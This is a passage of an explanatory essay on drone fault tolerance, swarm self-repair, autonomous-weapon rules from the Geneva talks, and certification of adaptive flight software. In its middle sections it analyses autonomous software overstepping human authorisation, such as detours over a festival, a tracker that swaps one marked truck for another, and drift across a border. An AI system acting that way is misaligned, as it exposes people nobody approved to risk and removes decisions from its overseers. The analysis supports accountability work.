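where T is the maximum total thrust and mg is the weight. For the drone that hovers at 40%, T/mg is 2.5 when all rotors work, which gives about 2.3 g. With two rotors the ratio is 1.25 and the limit falls to 0.75 g. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this formula with drag and a safety factor, and pass the lower limit to the software that plans the route, so it stops planning turns that the damaged drone cannot fly. The loss therefore does not stay hidden in the lowest layer of the software.

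They tested this on a real 1.15-kilogram drone. It carried a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around, because a camera that spins with the drone produces blurred images. Plates on the landing gear slowed the spin. In one test, someone jammed one of the hovering drone's propellers with a wooden stick. The software detected the stopped motor within 27 milliseconds, but the drone still fell from a height of 1 metre to 45 centimetres before it climbed back, turning almost twice a second. With one propeller removed, the drone flew through a room for 67 seconds at up to 1 metre a second while a person moved the obstacles. The drone also flew with a failed rotor through a small patch of forest, at 0.8 metres a second and through gaps less than a metre wide.

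These flights show that the method works outside simulation at a slow walking pace, but there were too few to show how often. The success rates come from simulated flights at 2 metres a second, with 20 flights in each group. The drone survived a stopped motor in all 20 and a lost propeller in 18, compared with 14 and 12 for an older method. The software detected the stopped motor in 0.028 seconds and the lost propeller in 0.184. It gave no false alarms and missed no failures, but with only 20 flights in a group, the true rate of either error could still be above 10%. The team names the loss of two rotors and strong wind as unsolved problems.

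Mathematical guarantees for flight on three rotors depend on what happens between the rotor failing and the three-rotor controller taking over. Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that under certain conditions a drone already on its path stays there after losing a rotor. They assume a reliable fault detector and an instantaneous switch to the three-rotor controller, and they tested the controller in simulation. The drone hit by the stick had a fast detector and still lost 55 centimetres of height, partly because of the blow itself. A regulator relying on the proof would need separate evidence about the moments just after the rotor fails.

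Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) used simulations to train controllers by trial and error to hover on three rotors. The reward depended on the drone's height and rotation rates, so the controller was free to let it drift sideways. This could save the drone and its cargo over an empty field, but in a town the spinning drone could hold its height and still drift from a car park to a playground.

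### Landing with half a motor

A weak motor may leave too little thrust to continue the flight but enough to land. Suhas, Salwan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness*, simulated landings of a small Crazyflie drone with one motor at 49.6% of its normal effectiveness. They compared three methods of dividing the work among the motors. A landing counted as safe only if the drone touched down at 0.35 metres a second or less, no more than 75 centimetres off to the side, and with little tilt or rotation.

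The best method depended on which motor was weak. With one method, the drone landed safely in all 30 trials with a weak second motor but in none of the 30 with a weak fourth motor. The researchers therefore chose a method for each motor and kept those choices unchanged for 120 new trials, 117 of which ended safely.

That result holds within very narrow limits. With a weak second motor, no landing was safe at 49.52% effectiveness, while all 30 were safe at 49.58%. When the researchers made the drone 10% heavier or reduced the thrust of all its motors by 10%, none of the 30 landings at 49.6% was safe. A parcel can easily add 10% to a drone's weight. The researchers also gave the software the identity of the weak motor and the size of the loss. In a real flight, the software would have to work out both, and if it identified the wrong motor, it could select a method that fails every time.

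### Recovering from wrong settings

Drones can also crash because of a wrong setting, even when every part is intact. PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller, has more than 1,200 adjustable parameters. Purandare and colleagues describe a delivery from a highly qualified manufacturer that led to several crashes on takeoff, which they took considerable time to trace to one parameter. In another case, an operator accidentally swiped the screen of a radio transmitter and changed a motor setting, leaving the drone with too little lift, but the team noticed the error before takeoff.

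The CICADA software follows a scheme known as MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). It monitors the drone's roll, pitch and yaw, and analyses whether they deviate too far from normal. It plans by selecting a response, then executes it by writing new parameter values or sending a flight command. The shared knowledge includes parameter values that are known to work. This loop sits above the flight controller's own feedback loop, and it changes the controller's settings but leaves the motors to the controller.

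CICADA's main response is to restore the known good parameter values and try to finish the mission. If this fails, the drone hovers in place or lands. A later version chooses between these responses based on how unstable the drone is. Another version, for drones without known good values, adjusts a parameter up or down, checks whether the instability decreases, and uses the result to choose the next adjustment.

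The researchers tested many configurations in simulation. CICADA recovered from up to 33.8% of the poor configurations, so most of these missions still failed. Hovering or landing prevented unsafe behaviour in 52.9% to 64.7% of dangerous configurations. An earlier study by the same team reported 72.7%, but many of its tests ran only once. In one of the team's flights with real drones, a misconfigured drone wobbled on takeoff, then completed its mission after CICADA restored the known values. This is encouraging, but the field study was a demonstration and does not give a success rate.

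The two ways of changing parameters affect accountability differently. Restoring known values returns the drone to a configuration that someone chose and can look up. After a series of small adjustments, the drone flies with values that nobody chose, and how it got there could be traced only through a log. But restoring known values can also undo a good decision. If an operator had changed a setting for a heavy load, the software could discard that change to keep the drone stable.

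### Repairing a swarm's network

In a swarm, the part that fails may be a whole drone. Suppose six drones map farmland, flying side by side, 100 metres apart, and each photographs a strip 100 metres wide. Their radios reach 120 metres, so each drone can exchange data only with its direct neighbours, and messages pass from one drone to the next. Then drone 3 hits a power line. Drones 2 and 4 are now 200 metres apart, which is out of radio range, so the swarm has split into a group of two and a group of three.

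Engineers describe such a network with a matrix called the Laplacian,

L = D − A

where D lists on its diagonal how many neighbours each drone has, and A contains a 1 for every pair of linked drones and a 0 for every other pair. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks*, explain why it is useful: the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of separate groups. One eigenvalue is always zero. The second smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, is therefore zero exactly when the swarm has split. For n drones in a line it is 2 − 2cos(π/n).

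| Arrangement | Algebraic connectivity | Ground photographed in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Six drones, 100 m apart | 0.268 | 600 m |
| After the loss of drone 3 | 0 | 500 m, with a 100 m gap |
| Five drones, closed up to 100 m | 0.382 | 500 m |
| Five drones, 120 m apart | 0.382 | 500 m, with four gaps of 20 m |
| Five drones, all above one strip | 5 | 100 m |

Closing up restores the network and raises its score above that of the intact swarm, although the swarm now covers less ground. The score is higher for more compact networks, and a chain of five drones is more compact than a chain of six. Gaps in the map don't affect the score, which is highest when all five drones photograph the same strip. An operator whose screen showed only network health would see an improvement after the crash.

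Real swarms may have hundreds of drones in irregular patterns, and many researchers now use graph learning to repair their networks. The software treats each drone as a node with a list of numbers describing things such as its position and the size of its group. It updates each node's numbers several times by combining them with those of linked nodes, then converts them into a direction and distance for the drone to fly. Training adjusts how the software combines the numbers until the moves reconnect the network quickly.

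After heavy damage, a swarm's self-healing tends to fail in one of two ways. Either so few links remain that little information passes between the surviving groups, or drones with many neighbours attract the others and the survivors bunch together, which researchers call over-aggregation. Lin and colleagues address both problems by linking the survivors to the last positions of the lost drones, which draws them toward nearby gaps instead of toward the largest group.

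In simulations of swarms of 20 to 1,000 drones, the method reconnected the network in every run after half the drones were destroyed at random. Each test was repeated 50 times. With 200 drones, reconnecting took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 21.4 for the same team's previous method. With 1,000 drones it took 33 seconds, while the previous method succeeded in only 68% of runs. But the simulated drones all flew at the same altitude, and every surviving drone knew the positions of all the others through a satellite link, information that drones would often lack in a war with heavy jamming.

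*Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reconnects split swarms without using reported positions. The software represents each disconnected group by an additional node, so that information can pass between groups that have no radio link. In simulation it reconnected all 8,000 split swarms tested, 5,000 of them from networks that started with 400 drones. The study measures coverage separately, using a dispersion score that is 1 when the drones are spread evenly over the cells of a grid and lower when they bunch together.

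In the larger setting, the graph-learning method reconnected every swarm and scored 0.99. A simple method that gathers the drones also reconnected every swarm but scored only 0.35. Another method scored 0.95 even though it reconnected none of the 5,000 swarms, because drones that never approach each other remain well spread. The gathering method needed a tenth of a second to plan, while the graph-learning method needed 18 seconds, or 11 with better starting values from earlier training.

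The repair also depends on knowing which drones have survived. In the design by Jiao and colleagues, a drone reports to the ground station only when it loses contact with a neighbour. The ground station presumes that any silent drone next to a confirmed loss is lost too, and applies the same rule to that drone's neighbours. The rule is sound if every report arrives, which the researchers assume.

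In the mapping line, drones 2 and 4 should both report the loss of drone 3. If drone 4's report does not get through, the station presumes that drone 4 is lost too. Drone 5 has sent nothing because it has lost no neighbour, but the station presumes that it is also lost, and then presumes the same of drone 6. The station therefore leaves three healthy aircraft out of the repair plan because one message is missing. If a drone still in the plan then collided with one of these aircraft, an investigator would need the station's list of presumed losses as well as the flight logs.

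### Sharing out the lost drone's work

After the network reconnects, the rest of drone 3's strip must still be photographed to finish the map. Task reallocation assigns this work to the remaining drones, commonly through an auction. The software on each drone calculates a bid, for instance the extra distance it would have to fly, and the lowest bid wins. If drone 4 would have to fly an extra 700 metres and drone 2 an extra 900, drone 4 would normally win. But if the detour would take drone 4 below its battery reserve, it makes no bid and drone 2 takes the strip.

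The result of an auction depends on how the drones calculate their bids and on which bids arrive. If the swarm is still split, each half may hold its own auction, and two drones may then fly the same strip without knowing of each other. An auction can also send a drone somewhere the operator never considered for it, and the original authorisation may no longer cover that flight.

### Why designers want emergent behaviour

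A swarm's behaviour is emergent when it results from many drones interacting under local rules and is not described in any drone's program. Engineers often aim for emergent behaviour in swarms, although they would regard unplanned behaviour as a defect in most machines. They do so because local rules allow any group of surviving drones to keep working, whereas a swarm that depends on one central computer stops when it loses that computer or the radio link to it.

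These rules are easy to read, but their combined effect is hard to foresee. Suppose the six mapping drones follow one sensible rule that a drone that loses a neighbour flies toward that neighbour's last position. After the loss of drone 3, drones 2 and 4 fly toward the gap. When each has flown 20 metres, they are still 160 metres apart, and each is 120 metres from its other neighbour, at the limit of its radio. A metre later, both of those links break. The swarm, which the loss of drone 3 had split in two, is now in four pieces, although every drone has followed its program exactly.

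A second rule could forbid a drone to leave the range of its remaining neighbours. Drones 2 and 4 would then stop 160 metres apart, and the swarm would stay split. Reconnecting it requires a third rule, under which the outer drones follow when necessary. The five drones end up 120 metres apart and the network is whole again, but the map has four unphotographed gaps of 20 metres, which none of the rules covers.

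With six drones, a developer could find all this in advance by simulating all 64 possible combinations of losses. But a swarm of N drones has 2^N possible damage cases, as Lin and colleagues note. For 200 drones, the number of cases has 61 digits, and the 8,000 scenarios in the 2026 study are a tiny sample of such cases. Differences in timing, wind and radio range multiply the cases further.

Developers can still prove some things about a whole swarm without predicting each drone's path, although these proofs differ a lot in strength. Jiao and colleagues show that a split swarm reconnects in a finite number of steps, but only if every update keeps drawing the groups together until two of them merge. That condition assumes most of what one would want the proof to establish. Lin's team shows that recovery takes no longer than the farthest drone needs to reach a common meeting point. In a square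 kilometre, with the meeting point in the middle and a speed of 10 metres a second, this limit is about 71 seconds. A person who approves the swarm can plan around such a limit, but cannot use it to predict whose house a drone will fly over while the swarm recovers.

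## When self-correction changes the mission

When people authorise a drone flight, they decide its purpose, its limits and, at least implicitly, who will be exposed to the risk. Software can correct a flight without changing any of these. For example, driving a weak motor harder changes only the means, so the people who authorised the flight can still answer for it. But if the software directs the drone to another place or at another target, it changes the mission, and the new mission may be one that nobody decided on.

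Whether a correction changes the mission depends on what people authorised. A drone that moves 300 metres sideways to avoid a storm stays within its mission if the approval covers a corridor a kilometre wide, but not if it covers a single street. An investigator therefore needs a record of the authorisation as well as the flight log.

Corrections that cut a mission short are a special case. A drone that abandons a delivery gives up its authorised goal, but few people would want it to wait for permission first. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), automatic transcripts of the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, Finland pointed out that onboard software can abort an attack after it is too late for a person to do so. It makes sense to be stricter with software that loosens limits than with software that tightens them,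 although stopping can hurt people if the drone comes down on a busy road.

Five cases show how well the distinction works.

| Case | What people authorised | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Motor fault in hover | A delivery, with a hover over the doorstep | The motor commands and the thrust reserve |
| Detour around weather | A delivery to a certain address | The route, which now passes over a festival |
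| Jammed drone near a border | A reconnaissance flight on one side of the border | The method of navigation, then the country |
| Lost swarm member | A search of a district for military trucks | The drone that searches one sector, and its sensor |
| Lost target | An attack on one truck that the operator marked | The truck |

### A motor fault and a detour

The motor fault comes closest to changing only the means. The drone hovers over the same doorstep, for the same purpose and within the same limits. But with little thrust in reserve, it needs much more room to stop a descent, which puts the person on the doorstep in more danger.

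The distinction is clear here if someone has specified how much reserve a delivery requires. If the minimum is 20%, the software may compensate until the hover command reaches 80%. If it continues the delivery beyond that point, it exceeds its authorisation. Nobody could approve each motor command, but continuing the delivery is a single decision, and there is often time to ask a person.

The detour serves the same goal but puts different people at risk. Suppose the direct route crosses 5 kilometres of suburb, where 2,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors. The detour is 6 kilometres long, with 300 metres over a festival that has one person for every 2 square metres and the rest over similar suburb. If a crash is equally likely on every kilometre and a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 2 square metres, the detour raises the expected number of people hit about 16-fold, although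 the drone flies only 20% further.

If flying through the storm makes a crash 30 times as likely, the detour roughly halves the expected number of people hit. But about 93% of the remaining risk falls on the people at the festival. The original route put them in no danger, and nobody considered them when approving the flight.

The detour therefore changes the mission, even when it is the safer choice overall. A test based only on goals and written limits would miss this change unless the approval excluded crowds. An operator can exclude them in advance, but the software then needs data on where the crowds are, and its map may not show a festival.

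### A border crossing and a different sensor

When jamming blocks satellite positioning, some drones in Ukraine can navigate by camera instead. This switch changes only how the drone navigates, whereas crossing a border breaks a limit.

If the software plans a route across the border because the landmarks there are easier to recognise, it has overridden a limit that people set. The drone may also cross by mistake. Suppose its position estimate can drift by 2% of the distance it has flown since it last recognised a landmark. After 30 kilometres over snow without recognising a landmark, the estimate may be off by 600 metres, so a drone that appears to be 500 metres inside the border may be 100 metres beyond it.

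When this happens, the drone has crossed the border even though the software has not modified the limit in its memory. A rule against modifying limits does not cover this mistake, although it makes no difference to the people below whether the crossing was an error. A safety margin that grows with the uncertainty about the drone's position would help more. If the drone had to stay at least as far from the border as its position estimate could be off, it would have to turn away after 25 kilometres without a landmark.

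The swarm is a harder case because all the written limits may stay the same. Suppose the lost drone's sector contains 3 military trucks and 40 civilian ones, and an officer reviews the swarm's reports before anyone attacks. The lost drone had an infrared camera and would have mistaken 1 civilian truck in 100 for a military one. The drone that takes over, because it was closest and won the auction for the task, has only a colour camera and mistakes 1 in 10 in the evening light. On average, the officer now receives 4 false reports from this sector instead of 0.4, so false reports outnumber true ones. If the screen doesn't show that the sensor has changed, the officer has no particular reason to distrust the reports.

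The distinction gives no clear answer here unless people specified the sensor. An officer who approved the search because of the infrared camera would say that the mission had changed, while the software's task list might contain only the sector and the time. Developers can remove the ambiguity by attaching a required sensor to each task, so that drones without it do not bid. The choice of sensor also matters for civil drones. If a drone with a zoom camera replaces one that measures only crop health, it may record people in their gardens.

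### A weapon that finds a similar object

If an operator marks one truck and the weapon strikes another, the end itself has clearly changed, but the software may contain no sign of the change.

A simple tracker stores a picture of the marked object and searches each new video frame for the best match. If smoke hides a truck for 3 seconds while it is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the truck may be up to 50 metres from its last known position when the smoke clears. The tracker has to search that whole area and could match any similar truck in it. The operator authorised an attack on one particular truck, but the software follows whatever looks most like the picture.

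Many trackers also update the picture as the object turns. After a wrong match, the picture gradually becomes more like the wrong truck, so the matching score in the log might dip briefly and then rise to an excellent match.

The answer is different if people authorised a category of targets. If a Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, breaks off its dive on a radar that has gone silent and later attacks another radar from its library, it has stayed within what people authorised. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the Chair of the Geneva talks drew a similar distinction when he explained the proposed definition of LAWS. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, as opposed to a class of targets within which the system determines what to engage.

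The danger of substituting one target for another also depends on the type of target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become targets only through their use, such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers. If a drone switches from one tank to another, the new target is likely to be military too, although it may belong to the attacker's own side. Another bus is much more likely to be civilian, and even the original may have returned to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions of the UN text did.

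### From "significantly" to "material"

A clause from the Geneva talks covers part of this distinction for autonomous weapons. In its December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS recommended that states prevent a weapon from "significantly" changing its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes. This expressly includes changes from real-time machine learning. The text does not define mission parameters, but the preceding clause mentions types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements, so it is natural to read the term as covering these.

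On this reading, a weapon may adjust its control gains or work around a broken rotor, but may not add a type of target. A tracker that updates its stored picture of one truck until it shows another would be an example of a change through real-time machine learning. The clause does not cover a detour that puts other people at risk, unless the detour also breaks one of the listed limits.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at an online consultation for observers in January raised concerns about the word "significantly". A few also wanted the text to require new training and technical support when AI systems are modified, because developers update such systems continuously.

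A threshold like "significantly" can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a weapon enlarges its search area by 2% whenever it finds nothing. Nobody would call a single step significant, but after 35 steps the area has doubled. A threshold can work only if the software compares each new area with the one people authorised rather than the previous one.

Bonnie Docherty read the draft then under discussion more strictly in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session on 1 September. The elements she thought worth keeping included an assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". This reading sets no threshold, so even the first 2% would need a person's decision.

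The revision that the Chair proposed during the same session did include a threshold, saying that the parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human executed or authorised the modification. The United Arab Emirates supported this wording, while the United States called the clause problematic both practically and legally.

Israel wanted to replace the condition about human authorisation with the words "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that a system could lawfully update itself within limits people had set beforehand, without a person's involvement during the operation. This is a fair point about changes of means, but Israel's wording would also permit changes of mission. A weapon sent to destroy a truck could instead attack an enemy tank 20 kilometres away, as long as the attack was lawful. Nobody would have decided on that attack, and if it went wrong, the commander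 could truthfully say he had ordered a different one. The clause also seems to add nothing, since unlawful attacks are already forbidden.

China feared that the clause might require human control throughout an operation, but the Chair's wording requires it only when the parameters change. The concern is stronger for a jammed drone, because nobody can reach it to authorise a change. The drone would have to keep to its original limits or stop, even if a small change would make the attack safer for civilians.

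Belgium asked which human the clause referred to. As drafted, the clause would have let an employee of the manufacturer approve new parameters proposed by the weapon. Belgium therefore suggested specifying "a human operating the system". This would improve accountability considerably, because an operator belongs to the chain of command and is more likely to know why the original limits were set.

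The threshold changed again on 3 September, when the Chair's revised draft used "material" throughout, including in paragraph 37(d), which from its position appears to be the mission-parameters clause. He considered "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. The United Kingdom had recommended "material" for a different paragraph, on legal reviews of modified weapons. It wanted a review whenever a modification had a material impact on the targeting functions or the anticipated effects, according to the United Nations transcript of that discussion.

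If "material" has the same meaning in the mission-parameters clause, it is an improvement, because it concerns the effects of a change rather than its size. Adding 10 square kilometres of empty sea to a search area may not be material, while moving the area's edge by 50 metres could be if there is a hospital just beyond it. But the Chair described the changes to the paragraph as mainly stylistic, so it is doubtful that he intended this shift.

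On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. The Chair agreed to record the statement, but recording it does not amount to endorsing it, and the statement does not bind other states.

Navigation fits this reading well, at least while the drone stays inside its area. Self-protection is less straightforward. A drone that drops low to escape a missile may only be changing its means, but it may also endanger a village it would otherwise have avoided. If it attacks the radar that guides the missile, it engages a new target. Under Türkiye's wording, that would be acceptable only if people had authorised such radars as targets beforehand.

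The group adopted its final report by consensus later that day, the Chair told a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Türkiye's reference to 36(d) suggests that the clause survived until the last hours of the talks, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not mention it among the deletions. But none of these sources quotes the clause as adopted, and "material" may not be the agreed wording because delegations kept negotiating after the 3 September draft.

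### Can the parameters be too broad?

A commander could comply with any of these versions by setting the parameters so broadly that nothing the weapon does would modify them. If the order allows attacks on any military vehicle in a district for a day, the weapon can switch from one military truck to another any number of times. The drafts did little to prevent this. The ICRC noted in the debate that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and argued that they should therefore not be diluted further. China wanted to delete scale, duration and area from the list of limits and keep only the types of targets. Israel, Canada and Australia did not accept that the measures were mandatory in all circumstances.

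The usual reply is that people can set parameters that are narrow and easy to check. Narrow parameters can greatly reduce how often a swarm encounters civilian vehicles that its software would mistake for targets. Suppose the swarm watches its whole area and such a vehicle appears, on average, once in every 1,000 square-kilometre-hours (area multiplied by time). An order covering 1,500 square kilometres for 24 hours, or 36,000 square-kilometre-hours, would lead to an average of 36 encounters. An order covering a rectangle of 2 by 3 kilometres for 20 minutes, or 2 square-kilometre-hours, would lead to an average of 0.002, or one encounter in 500 missions.

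People can also limit the number of attacks. The December text included the number of engagements, but the Chair's revision dropped it. Denmark welcomed the change, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the number of engagements put back. Norway argued that limiting the number of engagements before a person has to authorise more is a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Such a limit adds nothing for a single drone that destroys itself in its first attack, but it could prevent a swarm of fifty from repeating a mistake 49 times if it applies to the whole swarm.

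Limits on place and time are much easier to check than limits on the type of target. Software can compare the drone's estimated position and the time with the order every second and save the result. But a check on the type of target may rely on the same image recognition that confused the two trucks. An investigator needs the saved results, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to traceability or explainability.

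Even a very broad order helps somewhat with accountability, because a person gave it. A commander who authorised attacks on every military vehicle in a district for a day can't claim that the software widened the mission when it switched trucks, and a military court could ask why he needed so much latitude. The objection is therefore more convincing if the clause is meant to protect civilians than if it is meant to establish who made a decision. Protecting civilians requires rules on how broad the parameters may be in the first place, as well as a rule on changing them. The December text contained one such rule, a prohibition on using LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires.

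Narrow parameters also make self-healing less useful. If every task in the search requires an infrared camera and no other drone in the swarm has one, none of them can take over the lost drone's sector. The officer then has to send another drone or leave part of the district unsearched.

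## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

Setting limits for a mission helps only if the drone reliably keeps to them. Developers test whether it does, and an authority examines the evidence before the drone enters service. The authority's approval covers a particular configuration (the hardware, software version and settings) within a stated operating envelope, such as winds of up to 12 metres a second.

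*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) says that civil aviation authorities assume developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Adaptive control makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because a drone may take off in its approved configuration and crash half an hour later in a different one.

### What a clean test record proves

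Suppose a delivery drone completes 3,000 test flights without a crash. If the chance of a crash is p on every flight and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in n flights is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a drone completes 3,000 flights without a crash, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on its crash rate of about 1 in 1,000 flights. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher, the drone would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all those flights without a crash.

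| Upper bound on the crash rate | Flights needed without a crash | Time at 100 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

The last row is realistic. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion for a single system without a backup. Nobody can demonstrate a rate this low by counting flights, so authorities also rely on analysis of the design and evidence of how the developers worked. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, under which developers trace each requirement to the code and to the tests that check it.

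The rule also assumes that the flights are independent, which they rarely are. If the drone made its 3,000 flights on 30 days and only certain kinds of weather can bring it down, the developer has sampled only 30 days of weather, so as many as 1 day in 10 could still be dangerous. Similarly, if a motor was badly worn on only 30 of the flights, the crash rate with a badly worn motor could be as high as 10%. Adaptive control may also have hidden which flights those were.

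### How much of the evidence survives a change

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the flight count to zero, because the new version has never flown. In practice, engineers carry over the evidence for the parts the update doesn't change. If it changes only how the drone recognises a landing spot, the 3,000 flights still count as evidence about the motors and the battery. This reasoning holds only if the changed parts don't affect the others. If the new recognition software runs more slowly and delays the flight controller by a few hundredths of a second, the old evidence about stability no longer applies.

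Aviation has guidelines for deciding such questions. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and the company Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the procedure. Before modifying a system, the developer analyses how the change affects the original safety assessment. After testing the modified system, the developer confirms or corrects that analysis.

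A new environment can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 crash-free flights took place in strong wind, and the company now wants to deliver in a coastal town where 40% of flights would face strong wind. Sixty flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 5% in those conditions. The upper bound for all flights in the new town is therefore about 2%, or 1 in 50.

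If a drone learns in flight but its software resets every learned value before each takeoff, all 3,000 flights began with the same values and followed the same learning rule. They are fair evidence about that combination, at least for similar conditions. If the software keeps the learned values, flight 3,001 begins with values that no drone has started from before. After a month, a fleet of 100 drones would also contain 100 different controllers, and a clean record for one would be weak evidence about the others.

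### Freezing the learned model

The simplest remedy is to train the model before deployment and not let it learn during use. The developer can then test the exact model the drone will run, and an investigator can later feed the recorded inputs into the same model to see what it does.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has chosen this approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA states that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Models must learn offline, and developers must introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. EASA describes this as its position "at this stage".

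The detailed specifications behind this statement are still a proposal, which EASA published in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency has not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain, for configuration control, and for monitoring after deployment. The paper does not mention online learning. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning need not happen in service, because a developer can train a controller in simulation and freeze it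 before the first real flight.

The restriction applies less clearly to a controller that adjusts two gains by a fixed formula, or to one like Neural-Fly, which combines a frozen network with changing coefficients. EASA's statement does not specify which adaptive systems the restriction covers, and for drones that question matters more than the general principle.

Freezing also becomes a problem when a model no longer fits its surroundings. The model stays wrong until someone replaces it, and each replacement needs new evidence. If a company makes 100 flights a day and issues a new version every month, each version completes only about 3,000 flights. Even with no failures, the company could not lower the bound on any version's failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, unless it can justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions.

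### Adapting within proven bounds

A frozen model may be useless when a drone suffers damage that the model's training did not cover. The alternative is to let some values change in flight, but only within a range that the developers have shown to be safe.

Wilkinson and colleagues explain that ordinary testing cannot cover an adaptive controller because its parameters can take infinitely many values, even within a limited range. Testers also struggle to define the correct output of a test, because it depends on what the controller has already learned. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend specifying when adaptation may start, restricting every learned parameter to a known, verifiable range, and defining a fallback in case a parameter leaves that range.

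Setting and testing a limit is straightforward when only one gain changes. In Charles Rohrs's well-known example, the loop becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17, so a developer might cap it at 8. The number of simulations grows very quickly with more parameters. Testing every combination of five values per parameter takes 25 simulations for two gains and almost 10 million for ten. For the 76 numbers that change in the controller by Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, the number of simulations would have 54 digits.

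An aircraft can be stable at every fixed setting within the range and still become unstable when the settings change quickly, so the developer has to limit the rate of change as well as test fixed settings.

Mathematical proofs can cover infinitely many values at once, but a Lyapunov proof puts no limit on how long the error takes to vanish. It also depends on a model of the aircraft. Jacklin points out that this model may no longer be right after damage, which is one of the main reasons for wanting adaptation. Jacklin adds that few engineers find these proofs easy to follow, so an official may hesitate to give them much weight.

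NASA has worked on these problems for a long time. In 2008, Jacklin reported that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for civil airspace, apart from those that use gain scheduling. Ten years later, Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reported that there was still none and listed five gaps:

- a way to write verifiable requirements for an adaptive controller
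- practical methods for proving its stability
- standard simulations for comparing designs
- tools that monitor the controller in flight
- an agreed plan for certification

Nguyen also notes that bounds make the controller more robust but less accurate at following commands, and that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft changes substantially. Wilkinson and colleagues were fairly optimistic that mathematical analysis could supplement testing, but they cautioned that some of the necessary tools did not exist yet.

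Bounds are also better suited to flight control because a limit on a gain directly restricts how strongly the motors react. Limiting the weights of an image-recognition network doesn't restrict its behavior as clearly, since small changes to many weights can make it classify a bus as a military vehicle. Freezing the model is therefore much easier to defend for software that identifies targets.

### Runtime assurance

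Runtime assurance lets a drone use a complicated controller that hasn't been proven safe, as long as the simpler monitor and the backup it switches to have been verified.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes how to build such a system for drones. An input manager checks the sensor data, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a backup controller, which the standard calls a recovery function. A switch ensures that only one controller sends commands at any time. All of these parts need verification to the level that a safety assessment requires, but the complex controller does not.

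The trigger threshold has to lie inside the limit that the aircraft must never cross, because switching and recovering take time. Suppose a delivery drone is flying toward a building at 15 metres a second. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can be relied on to brake. The monitor should switch when the distance to the building falls to

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, t the total delay before braking begins, a the deceleration and m a margin for position error. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 3 metres, this gives 6 + 22.5 + 3 = 31.5 metres. If the developer forgot the delay and the margin and set the threshold at 22.5 metres, the drone would hit the building at almost 8 metres a second, even with a perfect position reading.

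The switching rule also needs a condition for returning control to the complex controller. If control returned as soon as the drone was 32 metres away, the complex controller might fly straight at the building again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. ASTM advises designers to prevent such frequent switching. For example, the monitor could wait until the drone is 50 metres away and flying in another direction.

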